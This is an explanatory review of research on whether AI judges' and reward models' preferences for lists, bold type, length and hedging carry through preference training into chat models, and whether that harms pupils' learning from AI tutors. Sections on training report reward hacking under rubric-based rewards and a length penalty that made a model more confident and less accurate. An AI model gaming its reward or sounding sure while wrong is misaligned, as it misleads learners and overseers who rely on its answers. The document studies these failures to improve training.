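# Do the Formatting Habits That AI Judges Favour Harm Learning in Tutoring and Explanation?

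## What is the concern, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Many students now use chat models, AI systems that answer questions in ordinary language, as tutors. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI tutoring, reports that products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students. In training, these models learn much of their style from judgements about which of two answers is better, and other AI systems now make many of those judgements.

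AI judges have tended to favour answers that use bulleted lists, cover every related point and avoid firm commitments. The concern is that such answers win comparisons but teach poorly. A pupil might be impressed by a thorough, tidy answer and remember little of it a month later.

### How preferences shape a chat model

A language model starts out as a system that continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps that turn it into an assistant. Developers first train the model on questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to reply. They then collect many comparisons, in which a judge picks one of two answers to the same question, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts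 the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This kind of training is called preference optimization, which also includes methods that skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons.

The scores usually rest on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

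The function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that judges will pick A 73 percent of the time. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is −log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the judge's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the judge picked A and 1.31 if the judge picked B. Over many pairs, the scores come to reflect whatever features separate the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

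Those features can include layout. If two answers explain something equally well, one in prose and one in bullets, and judges pick the bullets 73 percent of the time, a reward model can fit that pattern by adding one point for bullets. The chat model can then raise its score by writing more bullets. A preference for one format over another when the content is equally good is called format bias. Developers do limit how far the chat model changes, usually by subtracting a penalty from its score when its answers drift far from those of the model it started as, but this restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

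The judges were originally people. An AI judge is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Lambert puts the cost of one human comparison at about a dollar or more, and of one AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but low in bias, while AI data is "low-noise and high-bias". Individual tastes partly cancel out across many human raters, but a single AI judge that favours lists applies that preference to every pair.

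Some developers also have an AI write a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a particular question, and then reward answers that satisfy it. Lambert reprints a prompt for generating science rubrics with 7 to 20 criteria per question. It lists completeness among the "important" criteria and conciseness as an optional one, for cases where brevity matters. Another rubric in the same book rewards answers for leaving out unnecessary detail, so whether this method favours long answers depends largely on the criteria.

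### One question, two answers

Suppose a twelve-year-old asks a chat model why there are seasons. Here is answer (a):

> Several factors influence the seasons:
>
> - **Axial tilt:** The Earth's axis leans by about 23.4 degrees.
> - **Orbit:** The Earth takes about 365 days to go round the Sun.
> - **Angle of sunlight:** The Sun is generally higher in the sky in summer.
> - **Day length:** Summer days are longer than winter days.
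> - **Hemispheres:** The north and the south have opposite seasons.
> - **Distance:** The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, so distance is not the main cause.
> - **Local climate:** Oceans, winds and altitude may also play a role.
>
> Keep in mind that not every place has four seasons, and that the date on which each season starts depends on the definition. Astronomers think that a collision early in the Earth's history may have caused the tilt, but they are not certain.

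And here is answer (b):

> The Earth's axis leans, and it keeps pointing the same way while the Earth goes round the Sun. In June the northern half leans towards the Sun, and it is warm there because sunlight hits it more directly and the days are longer. Six months later the Earth is on the other side of the Sun, so the same lean points the northern half away, and the north has winter. What season does Australia, in the southern half, have in June?

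Both answers are accurate. Answer (a) is about 50% longer and contains more facts, including one about distance, missing from answer (b), that could correct a pupil's belief that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. Answer (b) explains how the lean produces warmth and long days, while answer (a) puts the lean, the sunlight and the day length in separate bullets and leaves the pupil to connect them. Answer (b) also ends by giving the pupil something to work out.

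Answer (a) shows all three habits. Bulleting means breaking an answer into list items, often with headings and bold labels, and it can be done without changing the content. To test how reward models and AI judges respond to layout, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, turned a sentence naming three benefits of exercise into a numbered list of the same three benefits.

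Exhaustiveness means covering every related point, whether or not the learner needs it now. It differs from wordiness, which means using more words than an idea needs, because an exhaustive answer can cover a dozen ideas concisely. Both make an answer longer, so researchers cannot distinguish them by measuring length alone.

Hedging is wording that weakens commitment, and it covers three different things:

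- Stated uncertainty tells the reader how sure anyone is of a particular claim. The remark about the collision is an example.
- An added caveat attaches an exception or a condition, as when answer (a) mentions that some places do not have four seasons.
- Vagueness leaves out specific content. "Several factors influence the seasons" is vague, since it would be just as true of the price of bread.

A pupil could plausibly benefit from one of these habits and be harmed by another, so experiments on one do not establish the effects of the others. Training may also encourage vagueness for a separate reason. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements are harder to prove wrong, so the judgements in training data may penalise them less.

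### What counts as learning

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, explain that it can process only a few new elements at a time, but that this limit effectively disappears for material already in long-term memory. Their example is the English word "characteristics". A fluent reader takes it in as one element, while someone learning to read English has to process many separate squiggles and how they fit together.

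Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material relative to what the learner already knows, so an explanation that overloads a beginner may be easy for an expert. Extraneous load comes from how the instruction presents the material and what it makes the learner do. According to *Cognitive load, affect, and regulatory strategies*, the two add together, and learning suffers when the total exceeds working memory capacity. Older accounts include a third kind, germane load, but *Can students benefit from prompting during experimentation?* reports that later studies found it largely overlaps with intrinsic load.

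To understand the seasons, a pupil has to keep in mind at once that the Earth's tilt stays fixed, that the Earth moves, and that the angle of sunlight changes. This is intrinsic load, and neither answer can remove it. Answer (a) might add extraneous load, because the pupil must work out which bullets belong together, but its labels might also reduce that load by making each part easy to find. The theory gives us a reason to ask whether a format adds or reduces extraneous load, but only an experiment can answer that question.

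An experiment also needs to measure learning separately from performance. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports long-term retention and transfer, and performance as what an observer can measure during practice or immediately after it. Either can occur without the other. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1930 study in which Tolman and Honzik put rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group got no food at the end of the maze until day 11, and until then made as many errors as rats that never got any. Once the food appeared, this group's errors fell almost at once to the level of rats that had received food there from the start, because the group had already learned the maze.

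The opposite case matters more for AI tutors. Soderstrom and Bjork report that practising one thing repeatedly in one block usually improves short-term performance, while spacing it out usually leads to better long-term learning. They add that learners often take good performance during practice as a sign that they have learned, and so may prefer the worse method.

Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, apply the distinction to chat models, which can raise performance by doing part of the work. A pupil who writes a good paragraph about the seasons with answer (a) on the screen has shown assisted performance, which is how well someone does while help is available. Learning shows later, when the pupil no longer has the answer to look at. Pan and Bjork (2020) describe retention as keeping knowledge and skills over weeks,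 months or years, and transfer as applying them in situations unlike those in which they were taught. A teacher could test retention by asking the pupil a month later why there are seasons, and transfer by asking what the seasons would be like on a planet whose axis stood upright.

### The four links

The claim that these habits harm learning is a chain with four links:

1. Judges favour the habit, even when the content is equally good.
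2. Training passes the preference on, so that the chat model shows the habit more often.
3. The habit reaches learners in the tutoring they actually get.
4. The habit lowers learning, as measured by a later unaided test.

To show that judges favour a habit, researchers have to hold the content steady. If a bulleted answer wins because it is also more accurate, the judge was right to prefer it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore compared rewritten versions of the same answer, and found that reward models and AI judges preferred the altered version more often than not. People sometimes share these preferences, which matters if AI judges are meant to imitate people. But this does not show that the answers teach well, since a person can also prefer an explanation that teaches less.

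A model may not pick up the judge's formatting preferences, because developers can correct for length, mix in other rewards or release a different version of the model. Lambert gives an example in which the formatting habit did appear. Before preference optimization, a model from the Tülu 3 family, an openly documented set of chat models, answered a question about reinforcement learning in plain paragraphs. Afterwards it gave similar information in numbered lists with bold labels, plus separate lists of applications and challenges, even though the developers had used a form of training that controls for length. This single pair of answers illustrates the change but is little evidence of how common it is.

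Tutoring companies can also instruct a model to be brief or to ask questions, which might remove the habit before a pupil sees it. *TeachLM* (2025), a project to train models on real tutoring data, found that such instructions helped only in part. Three models set up as tutors wrote less than their off-the-shelf versions but still produced a "wall of text", and the problem seemed to grow as conversations went on. *TeachLM* suggests that instructions have less effect as the conversation takes up more of the text the model works from. Newer models may behave differently.

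Harm to learning is the hardest link to test. Adak and colleagues graded about 88 studies of AI tutoring by the strongest claim about learners each could support. Seventy-six had evidence at least about teaching quality. Only ten measured what human students learned, and one measured transfer or delayed retention. Many of the others did not set out to measure learning, so the low count is not a criticism of them, but it leaves little direct evidence on the question.

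Some of these links could also hold without the others. If AI judges did not favour lists, chat models might still have picked up the habit from human raters or from the text they trained on, and pupils would be no better off. Judges might also strongly favour lists, and training might make lists more common, without any effect on what pupils remember.

"Lowers learning" can also mean two things: that pupils learn less than they did before they had the AI, from a textbook or a teacher or on their own, or that they learn less than they could have from the same AI with a better style of answer. The evidence on whether pupils learn less with AI than without it is mixed. *Generativism* (2026) cites a study in which students who had practised with AI scored 17 percent worse on a later unassisted exam than students who had practised without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of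 Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used the AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them.

Students can learn more with an AI than without one and still learn less than they would if its answers were better styled. Contractor and Reyes's experiment compared access to AI with no access, so it did not test whether students would have learned still more from answers with fewer bullets or fewer caveats. To find out, researchers would have to give similar learners the same content from the same AI in different styles, change one habit at a time, and test everyone later without help. Answers (a) and (b) would not suit this trial because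 they differ in layout, coverage, hedging and the closing question.

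## Do AI judges favour lists, length and hedging, and does training pass the preference on?

Researchers have tested dozens of AI judges and reward models, and most give higher scores to answers with lists and bold type than to plain prose with the same content, although people partly share this preference. The effect of length varies between judges, and some recent reward models penalise long answers. Judges tend to reward vague answers but mark down those that express uncertainty. Training can turn a judge's slight preference into an obvious habit in the trained model, and correcting one bias has sometimes strengthened another.

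### Lists and bold type

To keep the content the same, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list structure, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness). Because rewriting can change other things too, they had the model rewrite each exaggerated answer again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites. For length, structure and jargon, they used 100 short questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chat models. Four reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the versions. Three people also judged each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

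The study measures skew, the share of pairs in which a model prefers the exaggerated version, and miscalibration, the share in which the model's choice conflicts with that of the human majority. A high skew alone does not show that a model has departed from human taste, because people may prefer the exaggerated version too. Suppose a reward model picks the list in nine pairs out of ten, a skew of 90 percent. If people also pick the list in nine pairs but make their one exception on a different pair, they disagree with the model twice, so miscalibration is 20 percent. If people pick the list in only five of the model's nine, and prose in all the other pairs, miscalibration is 40 percent.

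The models preferred the structured version 89.5 percent of the time and the longer version 60.1 percent of the time. Across all five features, their choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 percent of pairs. Reward models' choices conflicted with people's in only about 15 percent of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any feature, and their skew towards lists matched the human one.

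Human annotators also favour lists. In a sample of 2,500 pairs of answers from the data used to train reward models, they chose the list 65.5 percent of the time when only one answer had list formatting. These were ordinary answers, so some of the lists may also have been better in other ways. Even so, the preference for lists seems to come partly from people. The reward models favoured other features much more than people did. Averaged over all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with the reward models' choices.

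*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study, found a similar result by counting formatting in answers that had won or lost comparisons. Among Chatbot Arena answers, which users judge, 39 percent of winners and 32 percent of losers contained a list. In AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 57 and 43 percent. The gap for bold type was much wider with GPT-4 (32 percent against 9) than with people (8 against 5). The two collections contain different questions and models, so these figures don't show exactly how much more GPT-4 favoured formatting than people did.

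Zhang and colleagues also had several models choose between answers with and without a given format. GPT-4 Turbo picked the answer with a list 76 percent of the time and the one with bold type 89.5 percent of the time. A judge can be neutral about one format and strongly biased towards another. ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, picked the answer with a list 50.5 percent of the time but the one with bold type 98 percent of the time.

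In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' preferences with benchmarks of world knowledge, safety and instruction following, and found no correlation. They also report a correlation of 0.999 between the style score and the overall score in a panel of four judges. This doesn't show whether the judges rewarded style or gave high style scores to answers they already favoured, but it does suggest that their overall score adds little information beyond the style score.

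*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on pairs of texts with identical content, one in plain prose and one formatted in Markdown, which adds headings, bold type and lists. An unbiased judge would declare a tie. Each judge's score is the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always picks Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Asking the judge to reason step by step before its verdict lowered the score to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

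Two people also judged 30 of these pairs. They chose Markdown 57 percent of the time on average, while every AI judge except GPT-4o chose it 73 to 97 percent of the time. In the Bharadwaj experiment, by contrast, people favoured lists about as much as the reward models did. Two annotators are too few to settle the matter. Markdown also includes headings and bold type, which people may like less than lists.

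Format bias does the most damage when the plainer answer is better. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on pairs of answers from real user votes, in which style favoured one answer but users preferred the other. The models agreed with the users on only 20 to 51 percent of these pairs, where guessing would score 50. Four of the five models come from work published in 2024, but the newest agreed on just 23 percent. Because the researchers selected the pairs for this conflict, the figures show how the models judge when style misleads, but not how often it does.

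### Length

Soumik tested length in two ways. In 50 pairs, one answer expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length without adding facts. Three judges usually preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a full answer cut off at about 40 percent of its length, and all five judges picked the complete version at least 88 percent of the time. The judges could therefore detect missing content, but most also favoured padding.

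The second test comes closest to measuring a preference for exhaustive answers, because the extra length carried real information. But an answer that stops partway has usually left out something the user asked for, so the result does not show that judges would reward unnecessary detail, such as the remark about oceans and winds in answer (a), which a twelve-year-old asking about the seasons doesn't need.

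Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), however, concluded in *Reliability without Validity* that judges' sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. They ran 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on 2,391 pairs of ordinary answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. For every judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011.

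All five of Soumik's judges were among these 21, which makes it possible to set the results side by side.

| Judge | Markdown over prose, same content (Soumik) | Padded over short, no new facts (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict, ordinary answers (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |
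| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.0031 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the strongest preference for padding of the five and one of the lowest correlations. The two measures can differ because a correlation over ordinary answers does not hold content fixed. If a judge adds a point for every extra hundred words, but each extra hundred words also brings rambling that makes the answer one point worse, the two effects cancel and the correlation is zero even though the judge rewards length. A correlation near zero therefore does not prove that the bias is absent. Norman and colleagues warn against generalising from their result, since they used a single comparison prompt and switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it.

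A correlation can also mislead in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, where a correct solution can be short or long. Each problem had a concise correct solution (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). The study measured how often each model scored each correct version above the incorrect solution. An unbiased model would do so equally often for the concise and verbose versions.

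The oldest of the five, based on a language model called DeBERTa, did much better when the correct solution was verbose. Several newer ones did worse in that case and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a long correct one. Developers had trained these newer models on data selected to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this overcorrected. Yet one of them, Skywork-Llama-8B, still showed a correlation of 0.27 between score and length on a general benchmark, possibly because the longer answers there were better.

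Together, the controlled tests no longer support a general claim that AI judges prefer long answers. The preference for longer or shorter answers varies by judge, and for reward models it depends on how developers chose the training data. The 2026 results on lists and bold type are closer to the earlier finding that AI judges favour them.

### Hedging

The concern that AI judges favour non-committal answers is partly right, and the evidence for it comes from tests of vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions, most of them about research on language technology, where a good answer has to be specific. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the answer pairs, and AI judges also preferred vague answers far more than people did.

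In their example, which asks about the benefits of exercise, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and thereby lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer states that it "helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being". The vague answer does not sound unsure, and it touches on more topics. The models may therefore be partly rewarding breadth, which also makes exhaustive answers attractive.

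Judges respond quite differently to answers that say they may be wrong. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), five judges were given reference answers and marked other answers to factual questions as right or wrong. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to some answers and expressions of confidence to others, without changing the facts. Llama-3-8B accepted 95 percent of GPT-4's correct answers in their neutral form but only 48 percent with the doubtful phrases. The share of incorrect answers it rejected also rose, from 47 to 87 percent, so the phrases evidently made it reject more answers whether they were right or wrong.

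Doubtful phrases barely affected the much larger Llama-3-70B, which accepted 92 percent instead of 95. People in the same study judged by correctness and ignored the phrases. When AI judges compared a stronger model with a weaker one, adding doubtful phrases to the stronger model's answers switched more than 30 percent of the judges' preferences to the weaker model.

Those judges are old now, but Fein and colleagues found a similar bias in current reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A sensible ranking would be plain correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, then plain wrong, since a confident error is worse than a hedged one. But all five reward models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one by 22.6 percent on average.

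Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, built a wider test of 12 biases and ran it on 11 AI judges and 7 reward models. To avoid mistaking ignorance for bias, they counted only cases that a judge had got right before they added the biasing feature. The 12 biases include preferences for assertive answers over hedged ones and for answers with specific details such as numbers and technical terms. They report significant biases that vary considerably from judge to judge.

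A judge could favour both specific details and vague statements, because details look precise and vague statements can cover a wide range of topics, though neither makes an answer correct. In answer (a), such a judge would probably approve of "Several factors influence the seasons" and mark the answer down for admitting that astronomers are not certain about the collision. None of these experiments tested the effect of adding caveats alone. That effect is hard to predict, because a caveat adds coverage but can make an answer sound less sure.

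### How selection magnifies a preference

Suppose that a judge gives each answer the score

reward = quality + 0.5 × style,

where quality covers everything that the judge is right to value and style covers lists, bold type and similar features. Among the answers that a model might write to one question, let quality and style vary independently, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. For n = 16 the calculation runs as follows.

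1. The variance of the reward is 1² + 0.5² = 1.25, so its standard deviation is about 1.118.
2. The highest of 16 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 1.766 on average. The winning answer's reward is therefore about 1.766 × 1.118 ≈ 1.97.
3. An answer with reward R has an expected quality of (1/1.25) × R = 0.8R and an expected style of (0.5/1.25) × R = 0.4R.
4. On average the winner is thus about 1.58 standard deviations (SD) above the mean in quality and 0.79 SD above it in style.

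Nobody asked for more lists, but selection has produced them, along with a larger gain in quality. To see what this does to a pupil, let

learning = a × quality − c × style,

where a is the benefit of one SD of quality and c is the harm of one SD of style. Selection changes learning by 1.58a − 0.79c, which is negative only when c exceeds 2a. Style would have to do more than twice as much harm per SD as quality does good. Choosing among 100 answers instead of 16 would not alter this threshold, because both gains grow in the same proportion.

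So a judge with a moderate bias towards lists need not make a model a worse teacher than it was before, but it can still leave the model a worse teacher than an unbiased judge would have. A judge that ignored style would have raised quality by 1.77 SD and left style unchanged on average. Compared with that judge, the biased one reduces the pupil's learning by 0.19a + 0.79c. Learning suffers even if lists are harmless (c = 0), because the biased judge rejects some good answers in favour of better-looking ones. If lists help learning, c is negative, and if they help enough, the bias is a benefit.

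The threshold also depends on how much the answers differ in quality. When the model is already good at a topic and nearly all its answers are right, the judge has little to choose on except style. Suppose the standard deviation of quality is only 0.5 while style varies as before. The winner then gains about 0.62 in quality and 1.25 in style, and learning falls once c exceeds a/2.

This model is simplified. Quality and style may be related in practice, and training changes the answers an AI writes instead of just choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues argue that training readily exploits formatting because changing an answer's format is easier than improving its content.

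### What happened in training

A very small amount of biased data is enough to make a reward model prefer lists. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 pairs of answers, having removed every pair that contained any of the formats under study. A reward model trained on these pairs chose lists only 51 percent of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list always won. Adding about 100 such pairs, or 0.14 percent of the data, raised the preference for lists to 71.5 percent, and adding about 500, or 0.7 percent, raised it to 77.5 percent. When the added pairs favoured bold type instead, 0.7 percent was enough to raise the preference for bold from 57.5 to 88 percent.

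Zhang and colleagues then tested how such reward models affect chat models. They used best-of-n sampling with a reward model biased towards lists and bold type. As n rose from 1 to 256, the share of answers with lists rose from 57 to 64 percent, and the share with bold type from 43 to 52 percent. They also trained a model directly on pairs of its own answers, the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. This made both formats more common, even when the reward model had not been trained on the extra biased data. Training in several rounds, with the model writing new answers each time, increased both formats far more than one round with the same number of questions.

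These experiments used small models, and the researchers planted most of the bias themselves. They show that training can pass a preference on, but not how much of it reaches a commercial chat model. Results for publicly available models are less consistent. In the same study, 79 percent of answers from Google's Gemma-2-9B contained lists. After further preference optimization, the figure rose to 82 percent in one version and fell to 76 percent in another. Bold type became more common in both.

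Answers often get longer as well. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) used the reward model FsfairX to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained two chat models on the resulting pairs. One model's answers became 20 percent longer and the other's 28 percent longer.

Training on rubrics, or checklists of criteria, can have a similar effect. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's answers nearly tripled in length during such training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, they grew from 2,067 to 3,444. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to criteria that require something to be absent, such as an error. Longer answers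 also contain more claims, any of which could be wrong. The researchers describe these as correlations and do not claim to have shown that the rubrics caused the growth.

Rewarding answers for meeting a list of criteria does not always make them longer. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on prompts that each had detailed instructions and about seven criteria selected by experts. The number of answers with a perfect score on 81 test prompts rose from 21 to 30, while average length fell by a third, from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or word fragments). Training lasted only 50 steps, however, and length showed no clear trend across the training batches.

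### Correcting the judges

The simplest correction to a reward model subtracts a fixed penalty for each character in a response. Shinoda and colleagues found that this controlled the length of the chat models' responses. With the penalty, responses from the model that had grown wordier by 20 percent ended up 4 percent shorter than at the start, and the other model's grew by only 7 percent.

The penalty also changed which mistakes the reward model made. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 50 to 60 percent on test pairs where the plainer answer was better, but fell from 88 to 82 percent on pairs where the more elaborately presented answer was better. A stronger correction, which estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts that part, changed these accuracies to 80 and 60 percent, respectively. Shinoda and colleagues instead propose suppressing the few internal units of the reward model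 whose activity tracks length or formatting. Their method avoided most of the trade-off, but with FsfairX it barely shortened the trained models' answers.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs in which an answer with an exaggerated feature always lost. The reward models' average conflict with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. For lists, conflict rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent, because the models' preference for lists had matched people's before the correction and was weaker afterwards. That change was a mistake if the aim is to imitate people, but it might have been an improvement if lists hinder learning.

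Other methods find a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a bias, and remove it. Fein and colleagues did this for length and for expressions of doubt, and accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed. After the correction for doubt, the reward models still preferred direct answers on questions they could answer correctly and hedged answers on questions they got wrong. Liu and colleagues select corrections for each new dataset, which raised accuracy on their style-conflict pairs by 18 percentage points on average. Chat models trained with one of the corrected reward models were less verbose and flattered users less, at similar quality. However, an AI judge rated the quality, so those ratings may be subject to the same kinds of bias.

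Correcting for one bias can also strengthen another. If the best-of-16 example included a third independent feature, a confident tone, the formula could be reward = quality + 0.5 × style + 0.5 × confidence. The winning answer would then gain 1.44 SD in quality and 0.72 SD in each of the other two. Removing the style term raises the gain in quality to 1.58 SD, but also the gain in confidence to 0.79 SD, because confidence now accounts for a larger share of the differences in reward. The correction is still worthwhile here, but the outcome can be worse when the features are correlated.

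Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) observed such a case in *Reward Bias Substitution* when they trained a small Llama model with a current reward model and penalised each token. Answers averaged 170 tokens under the strongest penalty, compared with 204 without it. The model's stated confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, fell from 56 to 41 percent. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. In runs without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy did not change from before training, which suggests that the penalty caused the changes.

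A likely reason is that hedges add words, so penalising length discourages them. Reward models also already tend to prefer answers without hedges. A pupil using this model would have read shorter, more confident explanations, and more of the facts in them would have been wrong.

The usual tests of a reward model would not reveal this. Developers check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, but training then leads the chat model to write different answers, and among those the corrected score may favour something else. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in it. To tell them apart, developers need to examine what the chat model writes after training, including features the correction did not target, such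 as confidence and flattery.

Lamparth and colleagues looked for such checks in 30 published works on correcting preference biases, and none reported enough to confirm success. In five, answers became worse in at least one setting, in two cases according to the team's own re-evaluation. Twelve others reported better answers from the chat model but did not measure whether other biases had grown.

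## Do lists, headings and bold type help people understand and remember?

Whether developers should correct an AI judge's preference for lists depends on how lists affect readers. Psychologists and document designers were studying this long before chat models existed, and in their experiments lists and headings usually helped people remember the items and topics that the format made prominent. But readers sometimes remembered less of the text around a list. Beginners also understood science texts better when the wording spelled out how the ideas were connected, and a writer can easily lose that wording when turning prose into bullets.

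### What bullets do to memory

The most direct evidence comes from five studies published together in 2014, which used health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes. Readers saw the same series of items either as a bulleted list or in an ordinary paragraph. Bullets improved recall of the items in three studies, though less when the items were unlike one another. In two studies, people who saw bullets recalled less of the surrounding text. Bullets also raised readers' opinion of the text in two studies, which fits the finding that human annotators tend to choose answers with lists.

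This suits a recipe, because a cook needs the ingredients more than the introduction, but in an explanation the sentences around the list may contain the reasoning. The bullets in answer (a) also mix a cause (the tilt), a length of time (the orbit) and a correction (the remark about distance), so they would probably help memory less than a list of ingredients. The studies measured recall of flyers, letters and recipes, not understanding of explanations, so they don't show whether a pupil would understand the seasons better or worse from bullets.

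### Headings and bold type

Researchers use the term signalling for headings, bold type, colour and other cues that direct attention to important information or show how the material is organised. A meta-analysis by Schneider, Beege, Nebel and Rey (2018) combined 103 studies of signalling, with 12,201 participants. According to Clearing House Unterricht's *Gestaltung von Lernmaterial* (2018), a German review of that work for teachers, signalling improved retention by 0.53 standard deviations and transfer by 0.33. An effect of 0.53 means about 70 percent of learners with signalled material remembered more than the average learner without it.

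Headings and bold words in text did at least as well as signalling in general. They improved retention by 0.71 SD across 57 comparisons and transfer by 0.35 SD across nine. Signalling also reduced cognitive load by 0.25 SD. These results count against any general claim that formatting harms learning, but the evidence on transfer, which is the better test of understanding, comes from only nine comparisons.

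Part of the gain may come from extra study time, since learners spent longer on signalled material (0.30 SD). University students supplied 108 of the 139 comparisons for retention. The effect for secondary pupils was smaller, at 0.34 SD, and the effects for primary pupils and for mathematics were too small to distinguish from zero. The benefit may also fade. Dyson and Gregory note in *Typographic Cueing on Screen* that, in research on print, bold type, underlining and similar cues helped most clearly when people recalled the material immediately after reading.

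Headings seem to work by drawing attention to a text's topics. Hyona and Lorch (2004), in *Effects of topic headings on text processing*, tracked adults' eye movements and found that headings made the sentences introducing each topic easier to process. Readers also mentioned more topics in their summaries. In a review, *Understanding How Headings Influence Text Processing*, Lemarié, Lorch and Péry-Woodley (2012) conclude that headings give readers a better mental outline of the text, which helps them retrieve its content. Headings often improve free recall, where people write down everything they remember, but typically make no difference when people only have to recognise specific statements.

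An experiment by Lorch, Lemarié and Chen (2013), in *Signaling topic structure via headings or preview sentences*, shows that visual prominence helps readers remember a text's topics. They gave 134 students a text of about 1,500 words on energy, divided into 13 subtopics. Some students saw a bold, underlined heading at the start of each subtopic, such as "Air Pollution". Others saw an ordinary sentence with the same information, such as "One of the environmental problems is air pollution". Students who read the headings later recalled an average of 4.33 subtopics, compared with 3.15 for the others, a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations. The two groups scored about the same on questions about details (5.51 and 5.21 out of 13).

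In a second experiment, 120 students outlined a similar text. On average, they included 14.3 of its 17 topics when the text had headings, 13.0 when it had introductory sentences and 10.5 when it had neither. The difference between headings and sentences was no longer reliable. Lorch and colleagues suggest that students who know they need the structure will look for it and find it in plain sentences too. A pupil reading a chat model's answer usually hasn't been told to look for structure, so headings might matter more to that pupil than to someone writing an outline.

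Formatting that draws attention to one part of a text can draw it away from another. In *Effects of Headings on Text Summarization* (2001), students summarised a text in which all, half or none of the topics had headings. When only half had them, the topics without headings appeared in summaries less often than when the text had no headings. A similar effect may explain why bullets reduced recall of the surrounding text in the flyer and recipe studies. A chat model that bolds the wrong things could therefore leave a pupil worse off than plain text would.

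Lorch and colleagues cite earlier work showing that typographic cues, such as bold type, have to be used sparingly to be effective, and suggest that the same may be true of headings. Answer (a) has a bold label on every bullet, which makes each part easy to find, but a twelve-year-old can't tell from the labels that the tilt matters far more than the local climate.

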